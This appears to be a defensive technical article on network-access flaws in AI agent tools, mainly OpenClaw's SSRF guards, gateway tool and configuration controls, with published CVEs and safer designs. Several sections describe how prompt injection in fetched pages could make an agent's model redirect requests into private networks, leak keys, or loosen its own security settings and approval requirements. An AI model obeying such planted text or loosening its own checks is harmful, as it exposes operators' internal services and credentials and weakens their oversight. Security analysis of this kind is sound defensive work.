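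A program must repeat these checks for every redirect. An untrusted web server can pass every check and then redirect the program to the metadata service's address. Many networking libraries follow redirects automatically, so a program that checks only the first URL can connect to that address without checking it. Zagens turns automatic redirects off. Its code reads each new location, resolves and classifies the host, and pins that connection separately. The next section discusses which rules should apply to redirects that begin at a configured service.

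### CVE-2026-22181: a proxy between the check and the connection

OpenClaw's guard already pinned addresses when a researcher credited as tdjackey found a configuration that could remove the pin. OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) gives the technical details of the flaw, which is also numbered CVE-2026-22181 and affected versions up to 2026.3.1.

Many companies require outgoing traffic to pass through a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Operators usually specify the proxy in the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY`, `HTTPS_PROXY` or `ALL_PROXY`, which many programs read. A program that uses the proxy typically sends it the hostname from the URL, and the proxy looks up the name and connects.

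In the affected versions, OpenClaw's guard resolved the host of a model-chosen URL and checked the address against its policy. It then selected a dispatcher, the component that opens the connection. The dispatcher was normally fixed to the checked address. With a proxy variable set, however, the guard could select `EnvHttpProxyAgent`, which sent the request to the proxy without using the address the guard had approved.

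A URL containing a literal private address would still have failed the first check, so the danger came from hostnames. The owner of a hostname could give OpenClaw a public address and the proxy a private one, as in ordinary DNS rebinding. If the proxy uses the company's internal DNS, a hostname can resolve to a different address than it does outside, without an attacker changing any answer. The proxy also connects from its own position in the network, so it may reach machines that the agent's host can't.

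The possible harm depended on the proxy. One that refuses private destinations would have stopped the request anyway, while a simple one that forwards everything would have fetched the internal page. The published scores reflect some of this uncertainty. *CVE-2026-22181* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists 6.1 out of 10 (medium) under the current version of the scoring system and 7.6 (high) under the older one.

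A fix for an earlier problem probably introduced the flaw. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, its web tools failed with a "fetch failed" error because they tried to connect directly. OpenClaw's *fix: unify web tool proxy path* put page fetching, search requests and redirect resolution on one shared route that used the proxy variables. It also added a test confirming that the page-fetching tool used `EnvHttpProxyAgent` whenever `HTTP_PROXY` was set. The advisory doesn't identify the change that caused the flaw, but this one produces the behaviour it describes. If this change was the cause, the new test was checking for the faulty behaviour.

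The shared route treated page fetches like search requests, whose address the model doesn't choose. The fix in version 2026.3.2 separated the two again. URLs on the strict path now stay pinned even when proxy variables are set. Code that contacts an operator-controlled endpoint can still use the proxy, but the programmer must set an option whose description includes the word "dangerous". If the programmer forgets the option, the connection fails and someone will notice. Before the fix, the mistake went unnoticed because the connection still worked, but without the guard.

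Until they upgraded, operators could either clear the proxy variables for OpenClaw's processes or disable the page-fetching and search tools wherever untrusted URLs might reach them. OSV's entry for the flaw is dated 3 March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-22181 Detail* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 17 March.

The fix makes the tool connect directly, so users whose networks permit outgoing connections only through a proxy again can't fetch anything. OpenClaw has a setting for them, `useTrustedEnvProxy`, which is off by default. When it is on, OpenClaw still checks hostnames but lets the proxy resolve them. This is the same arrangement that led to the CVE, but it is now a deliberate choice. It is safe only if the operator controls the proxy and the proxy refuses private addresses after resolving the name. A later section covers such proxies.

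### A tool that never called the guard

These checks only help if a tool uses them. OpenClaw's image tool, which loads a picture for the model to look at, accepts a file path, a `file:` URL, image data written directly into the argument, or a web address. Up to version 2026.2.1, it fetched web addresses without any SSRF protection, according to OSV's *GHSA-56f2-hvwg-5743* (2026). It could reach loopback, office-network and cloud metadata addresses, even though the same program had a guard that would have refused them.

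The advisory rates this 7.6 (high) but lists several reasons why an attack would often yield little. The attacker needs a way to influence the tool's argument. The tool expects an image, so text or credentials from the metadata service would usually fail its file-type check. The tool also can't add request headers, which some metadata services require. An attacker could still reach the smaller set of internal pages that return images, such as security cameras, chart exports and screenshot services, and could use the tool to find out which internal machines respond.

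That is a serious enough problem for an office with cameras on its network. Version 2026.2.2 fixed it without adding new security logic, by sending the image tool's downloads through the existing guard, which applies range checks, redirect checks and pinning.

A page fetcher obviously takes URLs from the model, but a programmer can easily miss an image viewer, where a URL is one of four ways to supply a picture. Document readers, link previews and audio transcribers are easy to miss for the same reason. A reviewer therefore has to look for every place where the program opens a connection, including those that don't seem related to the web. OpenClaw now automates part of this with a check it calls the raw socket guard, which must classify new code that opens low-level network connections before that code can enter the program.

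### Docker Agent's defaults

Docker has an agent program with a comparable fetching tool. Docker's *Fetch Tool* documents the tool's settings, and the table compares the tool's defaults with OpenClaw's.

| | OpenClaw's page fetcher | Docker Agent's fetch tool |
|---|---|---|
| Private addresses | Refuses them | Refuses them |
| Protection against rebinding | Connects only to the address it checked | Checks the resolved address as it opens the connection |
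| Exceptions | Separate settings for two special ranges, 198.18.0.0/15 and fc00::/7 | `allow_private_ips` for the whole tool, which a list of domains can narrow |
| Proxies | Uses its own lookup unless the operator turns on `useTrustedEnvProxy` | Uses Docker Desktop's proxy for Docker's own domains only |

Both tools stop rebinding on their direct connections. Docker's documented list of refused ranges is shorter than OpenClaw's. Docker's list covers loopback, the three IPv4 private ranges, link-local, multicast, the unspecified address and IPv4-mapped forms. It doesn't include the testing range, provider-shared addresses or NAT64, though the code may refuse more than is documented.

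When Docker Desktop is running, outgoing requests can go through its proxy, where the tool's address check doesn't apply. While the check is on, Docker allows this route only for names in the `docker.com` and `docker.io` domains. The tool first looks up the name and keeps the request on the checked path if any returned address is private. If the lookup takes longer than two seconds, the request goes through the proxy anyway. This would be risky for arbitrary names, but here an attacker would need control of one of Docker's own domains to exploit it.

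Operators can also give the tool a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones. The tool checks both lists against the host as written in the URL, before any DNS lookup. A range such as 10.0.0.0/8 therefore matches only a numeric address in the URL, not a name that resolves into the range. With the default settings this is harmless, because the separate check on the resolved address still applies. But if an operator sets `allow_private_ips` to reach one internal service and blocks 10.0.0.0/8 to protect the rest, a URL whose hostname resolves into that range passes both checks. Docker recommends pairing `allow_private_ips` with a list of allowed domains. This avoids the problem because the tool rejects any unlisted name, whatever it resolves to.

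The list of allowed domains also protects credentials. An operator can have the tool attach fixed headers to every request, such as a token for reading internal documentation. The tool strips these headers when a redirect leads to a different host, but not when the model requests an outside server directly. Without the list, one link planted by an attacker could be enough to leak the token.

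## How the exemption for a configured service is kept narrow

On the example host, the search tool reaches its server through the exempt path. Assumption 3 requires that path to cover only this service, so programmers have to limit where else requests on it can go.

### OpenClaw's rules for a SearXNG server

OpenClaw added its own SearXNG search tool in version 2026.4.1. The tool's rules depend on whether the configured URL uses `http` or `https`, and on whether its hostname resolves to a private or a public IP address. The table applies the rules in OpenClaw's current documentation to five URLs.

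| Configured address | Where the hostname leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `http://localhost:8888` | Loopback | Accept, exempt path |
| `http://matrix-synapse:8080` | 10.0.0.5, private | Accept, exempt path |
| `http://search.example.com:8080` | 93.184.216.34, public | Reject the setting |
| `https://search.office.example` | 10.0.0.5, private | Accept, exempt path |
| `https://search.example.com/searxng` | A public address | Accept, strict path |

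An `http` connection is not encrypted. On the public internet, anyone who handles the traffic could read the searches and alter the results, which is a good reason to require `https` there. Far fewer people could do this inside the operator's own network, and many home servers have no certificate.

A public `https` server needs no exemption, because the strict path already allows public addresses. Keeping the server on that path also prevents it from redirecting the tool to a private address, according to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation. For example, if `search.example.com` answered a search with a redirect to 10.0.0.5, the tool would not follow it.

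OpenClaw looks for the server's address in its configuration first, and uses the environment variable `SEARXNG_BASE_URL` only if the configuration has no address. The configuration can also name an environment variable that holds the address. If OpenClaw's policy blocks that reference, the tool doesn't fall back on `SEARXNG_BASE_URL`, so it won't silently use an address the operator didn't select.

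### Who controls the DNS record

In the last two rows of the table, the operator writes the same kind of setting, and the DNS answer determines which rules apply. Whoever controls the hostname's DNS record may therefore be able to move the server from the strict path to the exempt one. This is an inference from OpenClaw's documented rule.

The tests for the address check in the OpenClaw (2026) source code partly support it. With made-up DNS answers, `http://matrix-synapse:8080` passes when it resolves to 10.0.0.5, and `http://search.example.com:8080` fails when it resolves to 93.184.216.34, so the check depends on the DNS answer for `http` addresses. The tests include a public `https` address but no private one, so they don't show how the tool chooses between the two `https` rules.

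Depending on DNS is harmless if the operator owns the domain, but some operators use someone else's server. Nous Research, for its Hermes agent, and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to model and search providers, both mention public SearXNG servers as an alternative to self-hosting. Suppose an operator configures a public server, and the server's owner later points the hostname to 10.0.0.5. The strict path would refuse that address, but under the documented rule the tool would treat the server as self-hosted and try to connect.

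The owner would usually gain little from this. An `https` connection fails unless the machine at 10.0.0.5 has a valid certificate for `search.example.com`, which an internal database won't have. The tool also rejects replies that aren't valid JSON, the data format it requests from SearXNG. The danger would be greater if the tool used one DNS answer to choose the rules and a later one to connect. The owner's real server could then receive the request under the looser rules and redirect it into the private network. Pinning the address and restricting redirects would prevent this.

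Choosing the rules automatically lets an agent on a laptop use the same setting inside and outside the office, even if the company's DNS returns a private address inside and a public one outside. A stricter design would have the operator state once whether the server is private. If the operator said no, the server would stay on the strict path even if its DNS record changed.

### Four limits on the exemption

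A safe exemption covers only one host and port, and redirects don't extend it to other private addresses. The tool must also send credentials only to the configured host, and the model must not be able to change that host through the text it supplies.

#### One host and port

OpenClaw applies the first limit to model providers. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that an operator who sets a local language model's address to `http://localhost:4000/v1` exempts the origin `http://localhost:4000` and no other private origin. The connection to the model can't use this exemption to reach the search server on port 8888. OpenClaw still refuses metadata and link-local addresses for model providers, even if the operator configures one, unless the operator separately opts in. This catches a dangerous mistake and blocks almost no legitimate setups, since people don't run language models at those addresses.

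OpenClaw's web tools have used a much wider exemption. Their policy for trusted endpoints, shown in sunkinux's code change *fix(web-tools): land #31176 allow RFC2544 trusted fetch range*, set `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` to true. The change added the 198.18.0.0/15 range for people whose proxies use placeholder addresses. The policy named no host, so code that used it could connect anywhere in the private network. It was safe only if programmers used it solely for addresses that came from the operator.

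One way to reduce that risk is to restrict which code can request an exemption. OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK subpaths*, a reference for plugin authors, lists an internal component called `ssrf-runtime-internal`, which OpenClaw reserves for specific trusted plugins that connect to local services.

The exemption also has to apply only to the service's own connection, because other tools could use an exemption that applied to the destination. The environment variable `NO_PROXY` lists hosts that programs should contact directly instead of through the proxy. If an operator adds `localhost` so that searches reach the local server, for example, page fetches to `localhost` will bypass the proxy too. OpenClaw therefore clears `NO_PROXY` while its managed proxy is active.

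#### Redirects

When a configured server redirects a request, the new address comes from the server, and the operator hasn't approved it. Rapid7 described a flaw in OpenClaw's search tool that came from treating such addresses as if the operator had approved them. The flaw affected searches through Google's Gemini, whose citations can be links that redirect to the source. The operator had approved Gemini as a search service, but not the addresses its citations led to.

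Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25120 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) records the fix in version 2026.3.1, which moved citation redirects to the strict policy. The entry rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 (high), while OSV lists it at 5.3 (medium). The lower score is based on the assumption that the attacker already has limited access and can do less damage.

A simple rule for the exempt path is to follow redirects only within the configured origin and handle all others on the strict path. A redirect from `http` to `https` changes the origin, so an operator whose server does this may have to enter the final address instead. OpenClaw's SearXNG documentation rules out private redirects for public `https` servers but not for private ones. A private server that the operator runs is less likely to send a hostile redirect, though an intruder who took it over could make it send one.

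#### Credentials

Many services require an API key, which the tool sends in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request. If the service redirects the tool to another host, the tool has to remove the key before it follows the redirect.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-32913* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's shared fetching code failed to do this. Before following a redirect to a different origin, the code removed four headers known to carry secrets, including `Authorization` and `Cookie`, and forwarded the rest. Services often use their own header names, such as `X-Api-Key` or `Private-Token`, so keys sent in those headers went to the new host. OSV's *GHSA-6mgf-v5j7-45cr* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 (high) under the current scoring system and 9.3 (critical) under the older one. The fix replaced the list of headers to remove with a list of harmless headers to keep, so the code now drops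 any header it doesn't recognize.

Two related flaws followed in April 2026. In OSV's *GHSA-68v4-hmwv-f43h* (2026), the code that downloads media kept even the `Authorization` header when a redirect led to another host. In GitLab's *GHSA-qx8j-g322-qj6m* (2026), the shared fetching code could resend a request's body to the new host. The body can be as sensitive as the key, since a request to a model provider usually contains the conversation so far.

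#### A host that the model cannot change

A tool often builds a URL from the operator's address and some text from the model. An operator might, for example, configure an internal documentation server and let the model choose which page to read. A programmer could be tempted to write:

```
url = join_url(configured_base, model_path)    # unsafe
```

Standard URL-joining functions follow the rules for links on web pages, and a link can lead to any site. The function therefore discards the operator's host if the model's text contains another one. With `http://localhost:8888/` as the configured base, the results look like this:

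| Text from the model | Resulting URL |
|---|---|
| `guide` | `http://localhost:8888/guide` |
| `//10.0.0.5/guide` | `http://10.0.0.5/guide` |
| `http://10.0.0.5/guide` | `http://10.0.0.5/guide` |

Joining the configured base URL and the model's text directly is also unsafe. If the base is `https://docs.example.com` and the model's text starts with `.example.net/`, the request goes to `docs.example.com.example.net`, which the owner of `example.net` controls.

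A safer version parses the operator's address first and lets the model add only to the path:

```
base = parse(configured_base)
url = copy(base)
url.path = base.path without any final "/"
for part in split(model_path, "/"):
    refuse if part is "", "." or ".."
    url.path = url.path + "/" + percent_encode(part)
refuse unless url.origin equals base.origin
```

Percent-encoding substitutes codes for characters that have a special meaning in URLs, so the model's text can't end the path early. The code refuses `..` because it means "one level up" and could lead outside the operator's chosen path. The last line compares the finished URL with the configured origin, in case the earlier steps contain a mistake.

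OpenClaw's SearXNG tool avoids most of this because the model never supplies a path. In OpenClaw's tests, the program takes the base `https://search.example.com/searxng`, adds `/search`, and puts the query after a question mark. It encodes the categories `general,news` as `general%2Cnews`. The model can also choose the number of results, but this only shortens the list after the reply arrives. A separate SearXNG tool also sets the query through a function that encodes it, according to a security scan by ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw add-ons.

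Claude Desktop goes further by keeping the model's text out of the URL entirely. According to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, it sends searches to the configured address exactly as the operator wrote it and puts the search terms in the request's body.

Nous Research takes a looser approach in Hermes's SearXNG skill, which is a set of written instructions for the model. The instructions include a reminder to encode queries when calling the search server with `curl`, a command-line download program. A capable model will usually encode them, but no code restricts the request to the configured server.

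### Untrusted results from a trusted server

These limits control where the agent connects, but they don't make the replies safe. Under assumption 5, the agent must treat the replies as untrusted, because even a search server that the operator runs returns titles, extracts and links written by strangers. ClawHub's scan found nothing wrong with the tool's connection to SearXNG, but it flagged the risk that text in web results may mislead the agent.

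OpenClaw checks the form of each result. In its tests, the tool discards a result whose title is a data structure instead of text, or whose URL is a number. Claude Desktop ignores results without a URL, uses at most ten, and cuts each extract to 600 characters. These checks prevent crashes and keep replies short, but a prompt injection can still pass them because it can be a valid title or fit within 600 characters.

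The links need the strict path as well. The mcp-searxng package, which lets AI assistants search through SearXNG, includes a tool for reading web pages. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) explains that this tool compared the hostname with a list of private names and addresses without resolving it, so an ordinary-looking name that resolved to a private address got through. The page reader could have this flaw even if the search tool's configured server was safe.

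Tools other than page readers also use links from search results. For image searches, OpenClaw's SearXNG tool can return an image's direct URL, which the model may pass to the image tool. The image tool needs the same checks as a page reader, but it lacked them until version 2026.2.2.

Searches can also carry information out of the operator's network. A SearXNG server normally passes queries to Google or Bing, although OpenClaw's documentation lists as an advantage that queries never leave the network. A prompt injection could make the model put private data into a search, and the network checks would allow it because the search server is an approved destination. ClawHub advises against asking the agent to search for secrets.

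### Switches that open the whole private network

Operators often discover network checks when something stops working. In a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, an OpenClaw user describes an agent that couldn't see images sent through Mattermost, a chat server the user hosted at a 192.168 address. OpenClaw's log showed that it had blocked the downloads because the address was private. The user traced the problem to OpenClaw's Mattermost plugin, which hadn't passed a network policy to the download function.

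The plugin only needs to reach one server, so the quickest fix, allowing private addresses for all such downloads, gives it more access than it needs. This excess access matters most when the same setting also covers URLs from the model. The next table shows what different settings on the example host would expose.

| Setting | Private services open to model-chosen URLs |
|---|---|
| Exemption for the search tool's configured origin | None |
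| Exception for one host in the page-fetching tool | Every port on that host, unless the exception names a port |
| Private-network switch for the page-fetching tool | Every private service the host can reach |
| Private-network switch for all tools | The same services, through any tool that accepts a URL |

A switch that relaxes the rules for one tool is only modestly safer than a global switch if the model chooses that tool's URLs. The proposed OpenClaw change *feat(web_fetch): add configurable ssrf policy* would let an operator relax the rules for page fetching without affecting other tools, such as the browser. A single planted link could still send the page fetcher to the database.

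The browser tools in ZeroClaw, another agent program, had refused every private host, with no way to make an exception. A proposed setting, `allowed_private_hosts`, takes a list of hostnames to permit, and the entry `*` permits all private hosts. Some operators will probably use `*` just to get a service working, because it is easier than finding the right hostname.

Defaults matter too, because many people never open these settings. OpenClaw corrected its browser tool's permissive default in version 2026.4.14, as OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* records.

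### Claude Desktop's separate rules for search and fetching

In Claude Desktop, a company's administrator can choose a commercial search service (Brave, Tavily or Exa) or enter the address of the company's own server as `customUrl`. The desktop app then sends searches to that service. The egress allowlist for page fetching, `coworkEgressAllowedHosts`, does not apply to these searches.

The administrator can therefore set `customUrl` to `https://search.internal.example.com/v1/search` without letting the model fetch pages from that server. When the model fetches a page, it supplies only the URL and can't add headers, a body or credentials. Claude Desktop checks the URL and every redirect against the list before it sends the request.

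By default, Anthropic's list permits only the model provider's address, so fetching any other page fails. OpenClaw instead allows the public web and refuses private addresses by default. Anthropic's default is safer, but it makes search less useful because the model can find a page and read a short extract but can't open the page unless someone has listed the site.

The list also covers commands that the model runs inside Claude Desktop's sandbox, so the model can't use `curl` there to get around the page-fetching rules.

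An administrator who wants the agent to read any page it finds can set the list to `*`, which Anthropic describes as allowing all hosts with no sandbox filtering. Anthropic's page mentions no separate check for private addresses, so it is safest to assume that `*` opens the company's intranet as well. Search requests would still go only to the configured service, but the model could fetch internal pages directly unless a firewall blocked it.

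## When the model can set the endpoint itself

The exempt path is safe only while the operator supplies the address on it. Released versions of OpenClaw had two flaws that let the model supply the address instead. Before version 2026.2.14, one tool accepted an address as an argument, which broke assumption 2 and let the model redirect a single call. Before version 2026.4.23, the model could write to parts of the configuration that only the operator should have controlled. This broke assumption 1, and the effects lasted until someone noticed and reversed them. Project files can also change endpoints, as the next section describes, but these two flaws required only the model.

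### A gateway address in a tool argument

OpenClaw's gateway can run on a different machine from the programs that use it. In that case, the operator sets the gateway's address in `gateway.remote.url`. An agent can have a gateway tool, which the model uses for administrative work such as reading the configuration. In the affected versions, this tool also accepted a `gatewayUrl` argument, which replaced the configured address for that call.

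An option to set the gateway address might be useful on a command line for an operator with several gateways, but when it is a tool argument, the model supplies the value. According to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), some tool calls passed this value unchecked to the code that opens WebSocket connections. The host would then try to connect to whatever address the model gave, including those of services on `localhost`, machines on the office network and the cloud metadata service.

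An attacker would usually have gained little, because most services don't support the WebSocket protocol and the attempt ended in an error or a timeout. But a machine that exists may refuse a connection at once, while an unused address typically gives no reply, so anyone who could see the results could use the tool to map part of the private network. An attacker might have been able to do more with a service that did support WebSocket.

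MITRE's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026), the official CVE record for the flaw, lists it as CVE-2026-26322 with a severity of 7.6 out of 10 (high). The score is based on a serious loss of confidential information, which is more consistent with a WebSocket service responding than with a timeout. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists no known exploitation.

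To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a way to call the tool, directly or indirectly. OpenClaw's maintainers note that usually only logged-in operators and trusted automation can do this, and that a random internet user couldn't unless the operator had exposed tool calls to strangers. They are right about people who send requests to the gateway, but they understate the risk of prompt injection, since text planted in a web page could make the operator's own model call the tool.

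The fix in version 2026.2.14 limits `gatewayUrl` to loopback on the operator-configured gateway port or the address in `gateway.remote.url`. The table applies the published rule to six values, assuming the gateway uses port 19001 and the remote address is `wss://gateway.example.com`, where `wss` means an encrypted WebSocket.

| Value of `gatewayUrl` | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `ws://127.0.0.1:19001` | Accept | Loopback on the gateway's port |
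| `wss://gateway.example.com` | Accept | The configured remote address |
| `ws://127.0.0.1:8888` | Refuse | Loopback, but the search server's port |
| `ws://10.0.0.5:19001` | Refuse | The gateway's port on another machine |
| `ws://127.0.0.1:19001/admin` | Refuse | Contains a path |
| `wss://gateway.example.com@example.net` | Refuse | Contains a username, and leads to `example.net` |

After the fix, the model can choose only between destinations that the operator's configuration defines. A simpler tool would let the model choose `local` or `remote` and keep the URLs in the configuration, so the program would never have to parse a URL from the model. OpenClaw has kept the override, according to its *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, but the tool no longer needs it for ordinary use. The tool normally reads the configuration through the gateway already running the agent, without opening a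 new connection.

### An override that carried a key

LiteLLM, the library that connects programs to model providers, had a related flaw in 2024. It can also run as a shared server. The operator gives the server a provider's API key, and other programs send it their requests instead of each holding the key. NVD's *CVE-2024-6587 Detail* (2024) reports that in version 1.38.10, a request could set `api_base`, the address of the model provider. LiteLLM sent the request to that address with the server's OpenAI key attached, so a caller who entered the address of their own machine would receive the key.

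The parameter makes sense in a library. A programmer who calls LiteLLM from their own code supplies both the address and the key, and may want a provider other than the default. On a shared server, the caller supplies the address but the operator supplies the key. LiteLLM's developers may have carried the library's options over to the server, which is an easy mistake to make because the code works correctly for every honest caller.

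A check for private addresses wouldn't have stopped this, since the caller's machine could be on the public internet. Removing keys on redirects wouldn't have helped either, because LiteLLM sent the key with the first request. Whoever receives the key can keep using it at the operator's expense until the operator revokes it.

NVD's entry, published in September 2024, links to a patch. In general, a server can prevent this kind of leak by refusing `api_base` from callers, or by accepting it only from callers who send their own key. The second option lets people with accounts elsewhere keep using the feature, but a caller could still name a private address, so the request would also have to take the strict path.

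The policy function given earlier covers only where a request may go, so an override needs a condition on credentials as well. Let O(*k*) be the set of origins for which the operator supplied the credential *k*. A request to a destination *d*, chosen by a supplier *s*, may carry *k* only if:

*d* is in R(*s*), and the origin of *d* is in O(*k*).

R(*s*) is again the set of destinations that *s* could reach without the agent's help. If the model overrides an address with `http://localhost:8888`, the request fails because that destination is outside R(*s*). The destination in the LiteLLM override is in R(*s*), since anyone can reach a public server, but the request still fails because the operator never supplied the key for use with that origin.

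The surest way to meet both conditions is to leave endpoints out of tool arguments. It isn't enough to remove the argument from the tool description that the model receives, because a model can write an undocumented argument and a careless program may pass it on. The tool should refuse any argument it doesn't recognise:

```
search(arguments):
    refuse unless every name in arguments is one of
        "query", "count", "categories", "language"
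    return send(config.search_url, config.search_key, arguments)
```

The address and the key both come from the operator's configuration, so no tool call can pair the key with a different address. A programmer who wants to test with a different server can put its address in a separate configuration file.

### A forbidden list between the model and the configuration

OpenClaw's gateway tool caused a longer-lasting problem because it could also change the configuration. It offered `config.patch`, which changes selected settings, and `config.apply`, which replaces the whole configuration. Each setting has a path, such as `browser.ssrfPolicy.dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork`, which OpenClaw lists as dangerous. According to Miggo, a guard in the tool checked each proposed change against a list of forbidden paths and allowed it if it affected none of them.

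Three times in the spring of 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers had to tighten the limits on what the model could write. The flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026) let the model turn off the requirement that a person approve commands, until version 2026.3.28 fixed it.

OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) then described a much broader set of settings the guard had missed. They included the sandbox policy, plugins, the gateway's login and encryption, connections to MCP servers (outside programs that supply tools to the agent) and the SSRF policy. A model under prompt injection could therefore have relaxed the checks on its own URLs, without needing the exempt path.

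Version 2026.4.20 extended the forbidden list and closed two indirect ways to change the settings on it. OpenClaw lets an operator set a policy for all agents and override it for one, so forbidding changes only to the shared policy would leave the override open. The guard also had to recognise changes to a single entry in a configuration array as well as to the whole array.

Three days later, going by the version numbers, the maintainers abandoned the forbidden list. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), they had maintained it by hand, and it had not kept up with the configuration schema (the full set of possible settings). The model could still change settings that affected command execution, proxies, encryption, credential forwarding, the agent's memory and some of the operator's own policy controls. It could also change the addresses for telemetry (reports on how the program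 is running) and hooks (connections to other programs that events trigger). On the example host, one such change might have sent the agent's traffic through a stranger's proxy, and the new setting would have survived a restart.

Version 2026.4.23 reversed the rule. Through the gateway tool, the model could change only a few prompt and model settings, plus whether the agent waits to be mentioned before replying in a group chat. The tool rejected every other change before contacting the gateway. The model could not change a newly added setting unless a maintainer put it on the permitted list.

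### Why the flaw was serious in an owner-only tool

The flaw has a score of 8.8 out of 10 (high) in OSV, even though only the owner's agent could use the gateway tool. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, OpenClaw withholds the tool when anyone else messages an agent, regardless of the configuration.

This restriction depends on who sent the message, but the danger comes from what the model reads afterwards. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a prompt injection that asks for a configuration change. The tool is available because the owner sent the message, so when the model attempts the change, only the guard can block it. The maintainers, who don't trust the model, kept the high rating for this reason.

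The flaw is worse because the configuration persists between sessions. An injection that redirects one call has to succeed again to redirect another, but a single configuration change can affect every later session, including those in which the model reads nothing hostile. An attack that usually fails can therefore still affect many sessions if it succeeds once.

The maintainers rated the similar flaw fixed in version 2026.4.20 as only medium, with a score of 6.0. They noted that a stranger couldn't use it to take over a gateway remotely without logging in, but this was also true of the later flaw, which scored 8.8. The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, and the 6.0 is based on no direct loss of confidential information, while the 8.8 is based on a high loss. The 6.0 seems too low, because a model that can relax the SSRF policy can probably read confidential pages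 too.

A model that can run commands on the host, as OpenClaw allows by default, could bypass the guard by editing the configuration file, `openclaw.json`, directly. The guard therefore mattered most to operators who had disabled command execution or moved it into a sandbox, and they were also the most likely to be relying on the guard.

### An example with 40 settings

Suppose a configuration has 40 settings, 25 sensitive and 15 harmless. One program lists the 25 sensitive settings and forbids the model to change them. Another lists 6 of the harmless settings and lets the model change only those. Under both programs, the model can't change any sensitive setting. Developers then add 20 settings, 12 sensitive and 8 harmless, and nobody updates either list.

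| | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Settings the model can change at the start | 15 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Settings the model can change after the growth | 35 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Sensitive settings among them | 12 | 0 |
| Harmless settings the model can't change | 0 | 17 |

Both lists are now out of date. Users will notice the gap in the permitted list when the agent can't change some harmless setting, and a maintainer will add the setting after someone complains. The gap in the forbidden list causes no visible problem until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

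Even careful developers will miss some sensitive settings. If they remember to forbid each new one 90% of the time, and each case is independent, the chance that they forbid all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

An allowlist can also fail if it permits a whole group of settings instead of individual ones, because the model could then change any sensitive setting that developers later add to the group. For example, a list that permits everything under "model" would also permit a provider address added there later.

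Some settings are also riskier than they look. OpenClaw warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to manipulate, so an injection that switches the agent to a weaker model would make later injections more likely to work. An injection that writes text into a prompt setting could influence every later session. Maintainers have to consider such effects before they let the agent change any prompt or model setting.

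OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) classifies the configuration flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, the same standard category as the missing ranges in OpenClaw's address checks. A list of permitted inputs is easier to use for configuration than for fetching pages, because an agent can do most of its work without changing any settings. A page fetcher has to reach most of the public internet, so its permitted list must be very broad and still needs exceptions.

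### What an agent loses when it can't configure itself

Many people use OpenClaw through a messaging app while they are away from the machine that runs it. If search stops working because the SearXNG server has moved to another port, an agent with enough access could find the new port and correct the setting in seconds. Under the rules in version 2026.4.23, owners had to correct the setting themselves.

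The agent also couldn't use the gateway tool to make the configuration safer. If it noticed that a private-network switch was on, it could tell the owner but couldn't turn the switch off, because the setting wasn't on the permitted list and the restriction applied to changes in either direction.

This inconvenience can also weaken security, because an owner tired of editing the file may paste in whatever address the model suggests.

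OpenClaw has since changed this again. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the gateway tool can no longer write to the configuration. To make a change, an agent now sends a request to a built-in setup agent through a separate tool called `openclaw`. The setup agent can act only through typed operations, which are specific actions with defined inputs, such as changing one setting or creating a new agent.

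A person must approve the change if a restricted session requested it. In sessions with Full Access, including those that have it by default, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without approval.

This default is defensible when an agent can already run any command on the host, because the agent could edit the configuration file anyway and asking for approval would add little protection. That reasoning doesn't hold when an operator explicitly selects Full Access but separately denies the command tools. OpenClaw acknowledges that a delegated change can still enable command execution in this set-up. The agent would then gain access that the operator had tried to withhold.

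Automatic approval also means that a prompt injection could again cause a lasting change if the agent reads the open web. Operators of such agents should set `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false, which requires a person's approval even in sessions with Full Access. OpenClaw also recommends denying the `gateway` tool and three others to any agent that handles untrusted content. The `openclaw` tool isn't among them, but operators have a similar reason to deny it.

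### Whether human approval is enough

OpenClaw's approval procedure has several good safeguards. In a messaging app, an authorised person, normally the owner, sees a summary of the change and presses a button or enters an `/approve` command. Replying "yes" in that chat doesn't authorise anything, so the model can't ask an innocent question and use the answer as consent. The approval covers only the exact change in the request. The request expires after 10 minutes or when the owner stops the agent's run.

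When the operator talks to the setup agent directly, a plain "yes" counts as approval. OpenClaw interprets the reply by comparing it with a fixed list of phrases, rather than letting the model holding the conversation decide what the operator meant. If the reply is unclear, OpenClaw can send it to a separate model call that receives only the reply and the pending change. If the meaning is still unclear, the change stays unapproved.

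These safeguards show that the owner agreed to a change, but not that the owner chose the value. Suppose search has been failing, and the agent reads a forum post that recommends `https://search.example.net`. It asks the owner to replace `http://localhost:8888` with that address. Many people would approve, because the request comes from their agent during a task they started and appears to solve a real problem. The new address would then count as operator configuration, and whoever runs that server would receive every later search.

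An owner can easily judge a request to reply to every message in a group chat. A new endpoint address is harder to judge, because the owner needs to know where it leads, who suggested it and which keys or conversations the agent will send there. A useful approval request would show all of this next to the old address.

Someone who approves 30 routine changes a week will probably read the next one less carefully. Most agents change their configuration much less often than they run commands, so approval is more practical for configuration changes than for every command.

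Approval also fails if the model can switch it off, as it could for commands in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.28. OpenClaw now requires the operator to either directly make or specifically approve any change that broadens automatic approval.

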